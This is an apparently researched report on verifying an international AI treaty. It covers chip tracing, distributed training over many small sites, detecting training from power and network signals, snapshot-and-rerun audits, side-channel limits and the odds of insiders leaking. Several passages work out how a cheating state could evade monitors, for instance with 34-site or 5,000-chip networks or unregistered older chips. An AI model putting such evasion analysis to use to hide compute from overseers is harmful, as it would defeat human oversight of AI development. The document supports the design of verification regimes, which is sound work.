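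The requirement targets companies like Megaspeed, but coverage is still small. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even if all 100,000 were Blackwells, they would provide only about 1% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of check on exported chips. In November 2026, negotiators were considering including it in the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the requirements,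 according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The version of the Chip Security Act a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several kinds of check. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" rather than random or short-notice, which could give owners time to prepare. The experience Allen describes supports this objection.

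The act would also be only a partial basis for a treaty, because it applies only to exports. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, and other countries would want the same assurance about the chips there.

### Could monitors trace 98.5% of the chips?

A treaty would have to deal with the millions of chips that owners bought before any tracking began. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, proposes requiring owners to report these chips. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would then look for the rest, using supply records, electricity data, whistleblowers' reports and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites that nobody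 has declared. Once monitors had found the chips, owners would move them into monitored facilities.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s. At $50,000 per chip, such a cluster costs $800,000, so the rules would apply to many universities and ordinary companies. Some would probably fail to report their clusters by mistake, and monitors would have to distinguish those cases from deliberate concealment.

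The AI Futures Project estimates that 98.5% of AI chips could be traced. Its Plan A relies on chip companies' customer records to find those outside the giant datacenters. The estimate is far above what outsiders have achieved with public data:

| Measure | Share of chips missing or untraced | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not traced to a named company in public data | 22% | 4.5 million |
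| Koopmanschap and Barten's limit | about 5% | about 1 million |
| Smuggled to China, Epoch AI's median | 3% | 660,000 |
| AI Futures Project's estimate | 1.5% | 303,000 |

A government with access to the seven American companies' records should be able to trace their 78% fairly easily. To reach 98.5% overall, monitors would have to trace about 93% of the remaining 4.5 million. That seems achievable for chips held by cloud companies and government-backed projects, which have customers, lenders and published plans.

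Smuggled chips are the main obstacle to counting 98.5% of AI chips. If monitors found every other chip but none of the 660,000 smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates are in China, they would count only 96.7% of the total. To reach 98.5%, they would need to find more than half of the smuggled chips, or about 80% if the true number is 1.6 million. The 98.5% estimate is therefore plausible if the Chinese government helps find these chips, but probably too optimistic otherwise.

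A worldwide percentage also doesn't show how unevenly the missing chips may be spread. China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. If all 303,000 missing H100-equivalents were there, monitors would have traced 98.5% of the world's computing power but only 83% of China's.

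## Could training be spread over many small sites?

The untraced chips could be spread across many buildings. If a state could carry out a large training run from thousands of ordinary offices and workshops, no single site would use enough power or release enough heat to attract attention, and a search for large datacenters would miss the project.

### Why do the chips usually sit together?

Developers usually train several copies of a model at once, each on a different part of the data. After every step, the chips average the changes from all the copies, so that each copy starts the next step with the same parameters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that this has traditionally required very fast networks. The copies also have to wait for each other, so one slow machine can hold up the whole cluster, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient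 Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper.

The information that each copy shares, called an update, contains one number for every parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to exchange updates for DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over connections of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical home upload speed:

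**2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days**

The 2 is there because each site both sends and receives. DeepSeek V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so training it this way would take more than 5,000 years.

### How can sites share less data?

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Every site starts with the same model and trains it alone for many steps, then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and begin another round. The researchers found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the data they send 500-fold.

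Sites can also compress what they send. The average amount per training step is:

**data per step = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (steps between exchanges × compression)**

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used both methods to train a model with 72.7 billion parameters. An uncompressed update would be 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes. Their sites exchanged updates only once every 30 steps. They sent the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, at lower precision, and saved the rest to add to later updates. This compressed each update 146-fold:

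**2.3 trillion bits ÷ (30 × 146) ≈ 530 million bits, or 66 megabytes per step**

Altogether, the sites sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

DiLoCo still requires all the sites to send their updates at the same time. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working, so the connection can be slower and the chips spend less time waiting. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, also lets the other sites continue when one fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation with eight datacenters in which the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second (Gbps) to 0.84 Gbps.

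### What have distributed runs achieved?

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Reported efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 | 110 Mbps up, 500 Mbps down | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 Gbps | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods between the same sites |
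| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 chips in 5 datacenters | 856 Mbps up, 1,322 Mbps down | About 65% of datacenter speed |

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that a distributed run can produce a useful model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/200 of the 10^26 FLOP in the example run.

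However, the reported connection speeds are too slow to move the data in the reported time. A compressed update is still about 2 gigabytes, which would take around 145 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps. Downloading updates from 19 other sites at 500 Mbps would take another 10 minutes. Lidin and colleagues report an average of only 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The sites probably had faster connections than the stated limits, so the run is weaker evidence for training over home internet than those limits suggest.

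Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but is a much smaller achievement. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the run a test of whether the system works. The developers stopped it after two days to save money, when it had used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B. Cruz believes it was the largest distributed run over the open internet, although 0G, another developer, describes a 2025 training framework that reached 107 billion parameters.

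No published run has trained a very large model across thousands of sites. Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips around the world, but its model had only 7.5 billion parameters.

Adding sites also makes training less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately. Epoch AI finds that training at eight sites instead of one takes 1.5 times as much compute to get the same model. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one. This may improve, as *SPICE* (2026) reports that adding copies reduces quality less when each copy exchanges fewer values with more of the others.

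Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute, since most of the work is generating answers for the model to learn from. A site can generate these answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way.

### Is this what the big companies already do?

The leading companies do train across several datacenters, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5, but for a different reason. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, attributes the trend to the difficulty of powering and cooling so many chips in one place.

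These companies link their sites with dedicated cables. Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) describes a commercial system that joins two datacenters 83 km apart over 12 strands of leased optical fiber. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives the system's capacity as 136 trillion bits per second, more than a million times that of a 100 Mbps connection.

Linking large campuses does little to hide them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) summarizes the design as 23 datacenters joined by 4,800 km of fiber. The average site would draw about 430 MW, nearly three times as much as the example cluster.

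A secret network would be more like the volunteer projects, with small sites and slow connections, but it would have one owner. The main limit Epoch AI sees on volunteer projects is that they are unlikely to gather enough chips to match the leading companies this decade. A state running a secret network would not have this limit, because it could buy or requisition the chips.

### What would a network of tiny sites cost?

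Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to estimate how well training across many small sites would work. It assumes that each site stays within MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unregistered clusters, has a 100 Mbps connection, and trains for up to 740 days.

| Compute after losses from distribution (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model (FLOP) |
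| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last row shows how much training speed a state would lose by spreading its chips out. The network would have about 75,000 H100s, which could complete an ordinary training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days if they were all in one datacenter. Spread over 4,706 sites, they could need two years to produce a model that the single datacenter could match in about eight days.

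Much of this loss comes from the small memory at each site. The network can train a model small enough to fit at one site, using far more text than is efficient, or it can split a larger model between sites, which then have to exchange intermediate results so often that the chips are idle most of the time.

Rahman based the simulator on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, so the larger figures are extrapolations. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the precise values above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

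The results are more worrying at lower thresholds. Two sites with 32 chips in total could reach 10^24 FLOP, the strictest treaty limit that Koopmanschap and Barten found.

### Could monitors catch a secret network?

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that monitors could very probably catch training spread over many small sites. They would have located nearly all AI chips at the start of the treaty, leaving few for a cheater to use. The network would need "tens of thousands of nodes", or sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician might report the operation, and a challenge inspection at one site could reveal the rest.

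Splitting up a cluster makes some of its traces smaller and others larger:

| Trace | Effect of dividing a cluster into more, smaller sites |
| --- | --- |
| Power, heat and cooling at each site | Shrinks until the site looks like an ordinary business |
| New construction | Shrinks, because existing buildings can hold the chips |
| Missing chips | Grows, because the same result takes more chips |
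| Places where someone could find the network | Grows with the number of sites |
| People who install and repair equipment | Probably grows, but more slowly than the number of sites |
| Internet traffic between sites | Grows, but is encrypted and modest at each site |
| Evidence of a violation at any one site | Shrinks |

Missing chips are a good clue to a hidden network only if the worldwide count of chips is very accurate. A network of 75,000 H100s would have been about 0.4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if monitors traced 98.5% of the total, as the AI Futures Project expects, the untraced remainder could supply about four such networks. The 34-site network would need 544 chips, too few for any worldwide count to realistically detect their absence.

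MIRI's point about technicians depends on the number of sites, and "tens of thousands" is more than its own later analysis supports. Rahman describes hundreds or thousands of sites, and the largest network in the table has 4,706. One crew can also look after many sites. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a 16-chip site would have a fault about every 130 days, and the 4,706-site network would have about 36 faults a day. Even if every fault required a visit, 18 technicians making two visits a day each could handle them. Installing the equipment would take more people, but far fewer than one per site.

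Accidental discovery is a stronger argument against a large network. Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance per year of attracting a suspicious landlord, electrician or police officer. Over two years, the chance that nobody discovers any of 4,706 sites is:

**0.999^(4,706 × 2) ≈ 0.00008, or less than 1 in 10,000**

With 34 sites, the chance that someone discovers at least one is about 7%. The 0.1% is an assumption, and a state could make discovery less likely by using military bases or other guarded property. But the calculation shows that MIRI's argument is strong for a network of thousands of sites and weak for one of a few dozen.

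Finding a site wouldn't necessarily prove a violation, either. MIRI's proposed treaty would allow someone to own a small unregistered cluster but not to connect it to others for a forbidden run, so the owner of one site could claim to be doing something harmless. Rahman expects internet monitoring to help little, because monitors can't read encrypted traffic and each site would use less bandwidth than an average American household has.

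Inspectors would have to find evidence on the machines themselves. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, inspectors couldn't search ordinary buildings at random, so they would need a tip. They would also have to visit several suspected sites at once, since a network that tolerates failures could keep training without the one they found.

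Rahman is less confident in these measures than MIRI was in its earlier argument. Rahman rates whistleblower programs "high" against companies and other non-state groups but "low" against states, and rates inspections "medium" against both. Rahman concludes that no single method would defeat a determined state, but that together they would make it possible to detect a secret network.

MIRI has also proposed requiring registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if it has less computing power. Rahman estimates that a cheater would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, which would increase the 34-site network to roughly 170 sites. At the same assumed discovery rate, the chance of finding at least one site in two years would rise from 7% to about 29%.

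### Should monitors look for chips instead of buildings?

Scher and Thiergart see distributed training as another reason to count chips instead of searching for buildings, because many sites could effectively act as one. They worry about small and medium-sized sites, such as those with 5,000 chips, and conclude that monitors may have to watch even relatively small datacenters.

Such medium-sized sites may be a more serious problem than the tiny ones MIRI considered. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would match the example cluster. By Epoch AI's scaling rule, they would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single site, so a one-month run would take less than two months. Each site would draw about half the power of the smallest sites that outsiders can usually find in satellite images. Having only 20 sites would also mean far fewer chances of accidental discovery, although an undeclared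 cluster of 5,000 chips would be much harder to explain away than one of 16.

Baker and colleagues also want monitors to rule out large scattered collections of chips. They treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, including monitoring devices on known chips, interviews with staff and intelligence work.

Chip tracking works equally well however many buildings the chips are in, but it has to include old chips. In experiments, Google combined two generations of its chips in one training run without losing quality. Rahman warns that a cheater could likewise add older, unregistered chips to a network, and that most chips already in use can't be given the security features future tracking would rely on.

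## Could a known datacenter hide what it is used for?

By tracking chips, monitors can learn which building the chips are in, but not what the chips are computing. A cluster training a forbidden model can look the same from space as one answering customers' questions, because both jobs use the same chips, power lines and cooling. A treaty that allows existing AI services but forbids large training runs therefore needs a way to check how owners use the chips they have declared.

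### How does training differ from serving users?

Running a finished model for users is called inference. The chips use the model's parameters to predict the next piece of text, add it to the user's text, and repeat, while the parameters stay fixed. Training also makes predictions, but then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, in a step called the optimizer update. Training requires chips to exchange results constantly, whereas in inference separate groups of chips can serve different users independently.

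Reinforcement learning blurs these differences. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, so it resembles the work of an ordinary AI service. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use the same software to generate these answers as to serve users. The paper cites measurements in which generating answers took from 70% to over 90% of each training step, although its own tests found 49% to 58%.

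The main remaining difference is that a public service sends the model's answers to customers, while reinforcement learning uses them to update the model.

### What would owners declare?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare what their chips are doing, and a treaty body would rerun some of the work to check the declarations. A weaker US rule, set by a 2023 executive order, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations until a new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

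A declaration gives monitors a specific claim to test, though it proves nothing by itself. The owner can keep the model and data secret by submitting hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Anyone with a file can recalculate its hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. Changing a file changes its hash, so the owner can't substitute different records later.

Chips could also sign records of their own work. Baker and colleagues report that chips can already do this to a limited extent, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough to rely on against a state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security features of this kind and those of its rival AMD. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

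### Can monitors account for every chip-hour?

If monitors know how many chips a site has, they can calculate how much work it could do and subtract what the owner has declared:

**unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared chip-hours − idle chip-hours**

The example cluster of 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Monitors have only the owner's report of how many of those hours the declared work needed and how many the chips spent idle. Electricity use is an obvious independent check, because every operation takes energy.

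Metering a datacenter's power draw is a weak check on hidden computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much energy Nvidia's older A100 chips use per operation. The amount varies with the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, which an outside meter cannot measure. In the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the site's declared capacity. Extra conditions, such as rerunning the declared work at a known chip setting, reduced this to 5.9% at best.

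Even 5.9% of a large site's computing capacity is a lot. At peak speed the example cluster could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP a month, and 5.9% of that is 1.5 × 10^25, more than it took to train a leading model in 2024. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take between six and seven months. The 5.9% is an upper limit from a different chip, so a real cheater might manage much less. Still, these figures suggest energy accounting is better suited to enforcing a high compute threshold than a low one.

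### Does training leave a recognizable pattern?

The pattern of a datacenter's power use reveals more than the total. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a datacenter's supply that took at least two readings a second. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, their method detected it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run.

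With 288 such recordings a day, a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms daily unless monitors combined the results. The method detects a rhythm that some inference services share, and it doesn't cover training without synchronized steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

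A sensor close to the chip does better. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other tasks. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip mostly waits for its memory.

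Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's supply current during the declared work and flagged anything that looked different. In a test with a single chip and a model of only 168 million parameters, this caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 100,000 chips each had that false alarm rate, monitors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips before sending an inspector. The method also needs a complete and honest recording of the declared work.

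Detailed measurements could expose the owner's model. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals like these to recover a model's design and parameters, so an owner would probably insist that sealed equipment analyze the readings on site and report only the result.

### What would network monitors see?

Monitors could also watch the cables that connect a datacenter to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would hash all data entering and leaving. The owner would keep the original data. Monitors could later pick hashes at random and have the owner send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work produced it.

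The device would use an optical splitter to send the owner a copy of the outgoing light, so the owner could see everything that monitors receive and confirm that it contained only hashes.

These network taps could help identify reinforcement learning, because a cluster that claims to serve users should be sending them a lot of text. Taps at the edge of the site, though, would catch only the results of secret work as they left. Taps between the chips could monitor training directly, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would require redesigning the equipment around the chips.

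### How would snapshots and reruns work?

Many of these ideas go back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed a complete system for checking training runs. Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind. The system has four steps:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the model parameters in its memory and records a hash of them.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the whole model.
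3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read their hashes. The owner has to produce a transcript that explains each one.
4. A computer reruns short segments of the transcript to see whether they lead to the recorded parameters.

The reruns would take place on a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The owner's secrets would be safe only if that cluster was secure.

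Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and the compute threshold is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold proves nothing, so Shavit considers a run that continues for at least the same amount again. At 10^15 operations per second each, 4,030 chips could do that second part in a year. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a 30-day period. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is therefore:

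**4,030 ÷ 100,000 × 0.95 ≈ 3.8%**

With 60 inspections spread over the year, the chance of finding at least one such chip is:

**1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90%**

Lower thresholds are much harder to enforce. At 10^24 FLOP, a cheater would need only about 32 chips, and inspectors would have to examine around 7,600 chips a year, or almost 8% of the company's total.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the system. Because of small hardware differences, a rerun never matches the original exactly, so the checker has to accept approximate results. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of such tests with fake records. One defense is to have the owner commit to the training data in advance, but this is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training.

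Rerunning has improved since 2023. *DiFR* (2025) found that checkers can verify a model's answers by rerunning inference, despite small differences between runs. That would help monitors confirm that a cluster's declared inference is genuine. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reruns selected parts of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but this reveals the model's training state to the checker. The paper also cites Hawkeye, a program that exactly reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, which could remove one source of mismatch.

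### Could devices block the communication that training needs?

Scher and colleagues' draft would also allow limits on how fast chips can communicate, so that they could run models for users but not train a model together. These limits would have to be strict, because distributed training can work with little communication. Monitors would also have to make sure that no data could bypass the controlled cables, for example by radio or sound.

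MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that a treaty makes it easier to keep a powerful state from leaking any data. In ordinary computer security, an attacker needs to succeed only once, but a state cheating on a treaty fails if a sensor or surprise inspection catches it even once. It also can't ignore or destroy the sensors, as an open attacker could, because it has to stay hidden. If monitors had a 10% chance of noticing the cheating each month, it would have a 28% chance of going unnoticed for a year.

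Monitors also don't have to stop every leak. MIRI would accept a few thousand bits per second, which is too slow to move a large model. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each would take:

**70 billion × 8 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 112 million seconds, or about 3.5 years**

Training across separate clusters would be impractical too, because a single compressed update from Covenant-72B, about 2 gigabytes, would take 37 days to send. But the same connection could carry about 600 characters of text a second, so this defense is much better at stopping a model from leaving the datacenter than at stopping its answers.

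A standard formula gives the maximum speed of any such leak:

**maximum bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal strength ÷ noise strength)**

Metal enclosures weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. Limiting a gigahertz of radio bandwidth to 1,000 bits per second would require the signal to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion, although one around AI servers would need openings for air and cables.

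MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight server racks, which are worth about $32 million. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks could also destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. The design came from three weeks of research, so its costs and performance are uncertain.

The checks differ in how much they reveal and how close they are to use:

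| Check | What monitors could learn about the owner's work | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | What the owner reports | Possible now |
| Chip-hour accounting | How busy the site is | Meters exist, but give loose limits |
| Power patterns | When training happens, and possibly model details from probes near the chips | Works on single chips; site-wide detection only simulated |
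| Network taps | Hashes and the amount of traffic | Design only |
| Snapshots and reruns | Models and data, if the neutral cluster is insecure | Some rerunning software exists, but not the full system |
| Communication limits | Little directly, but inspectors need access to the hardware | Many parts on sale; no prototype of MIRI's design |

### Who can see inside a rented or foreign datacenter?

A datacenter's owner may not know what its tenants are computing. The owner knows who pays, how many chips they rent and roughly how much power they use, but the name on the contract could belong to a front company. A tenant may also be able to hide its work from the cloud company with Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips. Baker and colleagues say this is the feature's more common purpose, but that its use so far is probably limited.

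Training is harder to recognize when a tenant spreads it across several cloud companies, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Shavit would address this by sampling every owner's chips as one pool. In the example above, expanding the pool from 100,000 chips to 10 million would increase inspections from 60 a year to about 6,000.

When the datacenter, its operator and its tenant are in different countries, each government can see a different part of the project:

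| Government | What it can usually obtain by law | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host country | Entry to the site, electricity records | Tenant's records kept abroad |
| Operator's home country | Contracts, bills and data the operator controls | Entry to the site |
| Tenant's home country | The tenant's code, data and staff | The operator's records, and entry to the site |
| Any other country | Satellite images and public records | Everything inside, without consent or a treaty |

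CoreWeave, an American company, has a large AI site in Norway, for example. Norway can send inspectors into the building, but the United States can do so only with Norway's consent. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 does let investigators with a court order make American cloud companies hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. But that law is for criminal investigations, and the data may be encrypted, so it is a poor substitute for routine treaty checks. China would have no legal right to see inside the site.

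National laws can also conflict. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If the US government ordered an American company to hand over data from its datacenter in China, the company might be unable to comply without breaking Chinese law.

The hardest case is a host government that protects the tenant. A country outside the treaty could rent its chips to a member that wanted to cheat, and no other government would have a right to inspect them. Baker and colleagues therefore want commitments from every country with large-scale AI compute, and suggest using export controls to keep the chips in cooperative countries. They also suggest making cloud companies and host governments report violations. If one failed to report a violation it should have noticed, that would be evidence that it was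 involved.

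## Could the people involved keep the secret?

A government that keeps inspectors out of a building still needs people to build and run the project inside, and any of them might talk. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying are three of the six main methods that Baker and colleagues propose for checking compliance with an AI agreement. These methods need little new technology, so states could use them sooner than most devices for monitoring chips. But their reliability is hard to predict, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

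### Who would have to know?

Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers credited for three well-known models. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. The lists probably leave out suppliers' staff and the people who built and maintained the datacenters. But a secret project wouldn't need everyone who worked on a commercial product.

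A state that built a secret site for the example cluster of 100,000 H100s might involve these people:

| Group | Rough number | What they would know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers and engineers | 287–1,254 | What the project is for |
| Senior officials and managers | 20–100 | What the project is for |
| Technicians and guards | 100–300 | That the building is full of AI chips |
| Builders and electricians | 1,000–3,000 | That the building uses a lot of power and cooling |
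| Suppliers and shippers | 100–400 | What someone ordered, perhaps under a false name |

Only the first row uses published counts. The others are guesses based on ordinary datacenters. The estimated total is about 1,500 to 5,000 people, of whom roughly 300 to 1,350 would know the purpose.

### How much could the others work out?

Managers of secret projects usually tell each worker only what the job requires, a practice called compartmentalization. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, thousands of lower-level workers knew nothing about the intended product, according to Shapin's *Loose Talk*. The army also restricted what many senior scientists knew.

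An AI project could limit what each worker knows. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full model. Someone who prepares training data, for example, doesn't need to know how large the model will be.

However, compartmentalization works less well if the chips themselves are illegal. An electrician who wires up thousands of AI servers in an undeclared building can report a violation without understanding the model. If the project uses a declared datacenter, the electrician sees nothing unusual, and only the far smaller group of people who know what the chips are computing can expose it.

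### What could give the project away?

Wasil and colleagues list employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers. Money can encourage them to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that a US program that rewards people for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But those people were reporting to their own government. In a secret state project, the government itself is breaking the rules, so a whistleblower has to contact a foreign power and may have to leave the country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state might see such rewards as paying its citizens to betray it.

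Fear of AI could also lead people to reveal the secret. Scher and colleagues point out that people working on a secret violation may worry about the danger of superintelligent AI. Many AI researchers have publicly expressed such worries, though a project's managers could try to avoid hiring them.

Spies and hackers can seek a project's secrets without waiting for an insider to volunteer them. A project can disconnect its cluster from the internet, but its suppliers and the ministries that pay for it still use networks that foreign agencies can attack. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence collection cheap and may weaken the security of electronic communications. It still predicts that human sources will become more important, because AI will also spread large amounts of false information. But AI could also make those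 sources harder to run, since a counterintelligence service might use it to predict where foreign officers will meet them.

A sudden stop in researchers' publications can also be a clue to a secret project. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to warn Stalin. This clue would be weaker for AI, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. A treaty banning the research would weaken it further, because everyone would then have a reason to stop publishing.

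Intelligence agencies could instead watch where researchers go. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough for agencies to follow many of them. It suggests using financial records to spot hiring, and interviewing researchers and people close to them. Suppose there are 30,000 such people and 10% change jobs in a normal year. A secret project that recruited another 300 would raise the number of moves from 3,000 to 3,300. An agency would probably miss that increase in the totals but might notice if several people from one team moved to the same remote town.

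### Did the Manhattan Project keep its secret?

The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the American public for three years, until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Because many workers stayed only briefly, around half a million took part altogether.

A declassified official history of the Manhattan Project records more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorized people, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, investigators looked into several Protestant ministers who had preached about the energy in uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless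 Bible college pamphlet.

The recorded leaks amount to about three for every 1,000 workers. At that rate, an AI project with 5,000 people would have about 15 leaks. Most would probably do little damage. German physicists heard rumors of an Allied bomb project and suspected one existed, but learned nothing more, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history.

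The Soviet Union did much better. It learned of British and American interest in a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the army set up the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass later passed information from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. None of the three knew the others were spying. An unknown person left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York. OSTI estimates that spying gave the Soviet Union its own bomb at least 12 to 18 months sooner.

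American security officers caught some people passing secrets in Berkeley and Chicago. But *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that they caught no spies at Los Alamos during the war, despite reading mail and listening to phone calls. Historians did not identify a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

Four spies among perhaps 4,000 workers would be one in 1,000. If each person in a secret AI project had the same 0.1% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy among 287 people, the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4, would be:

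**1 − 0.999^287 ≈ 25%**

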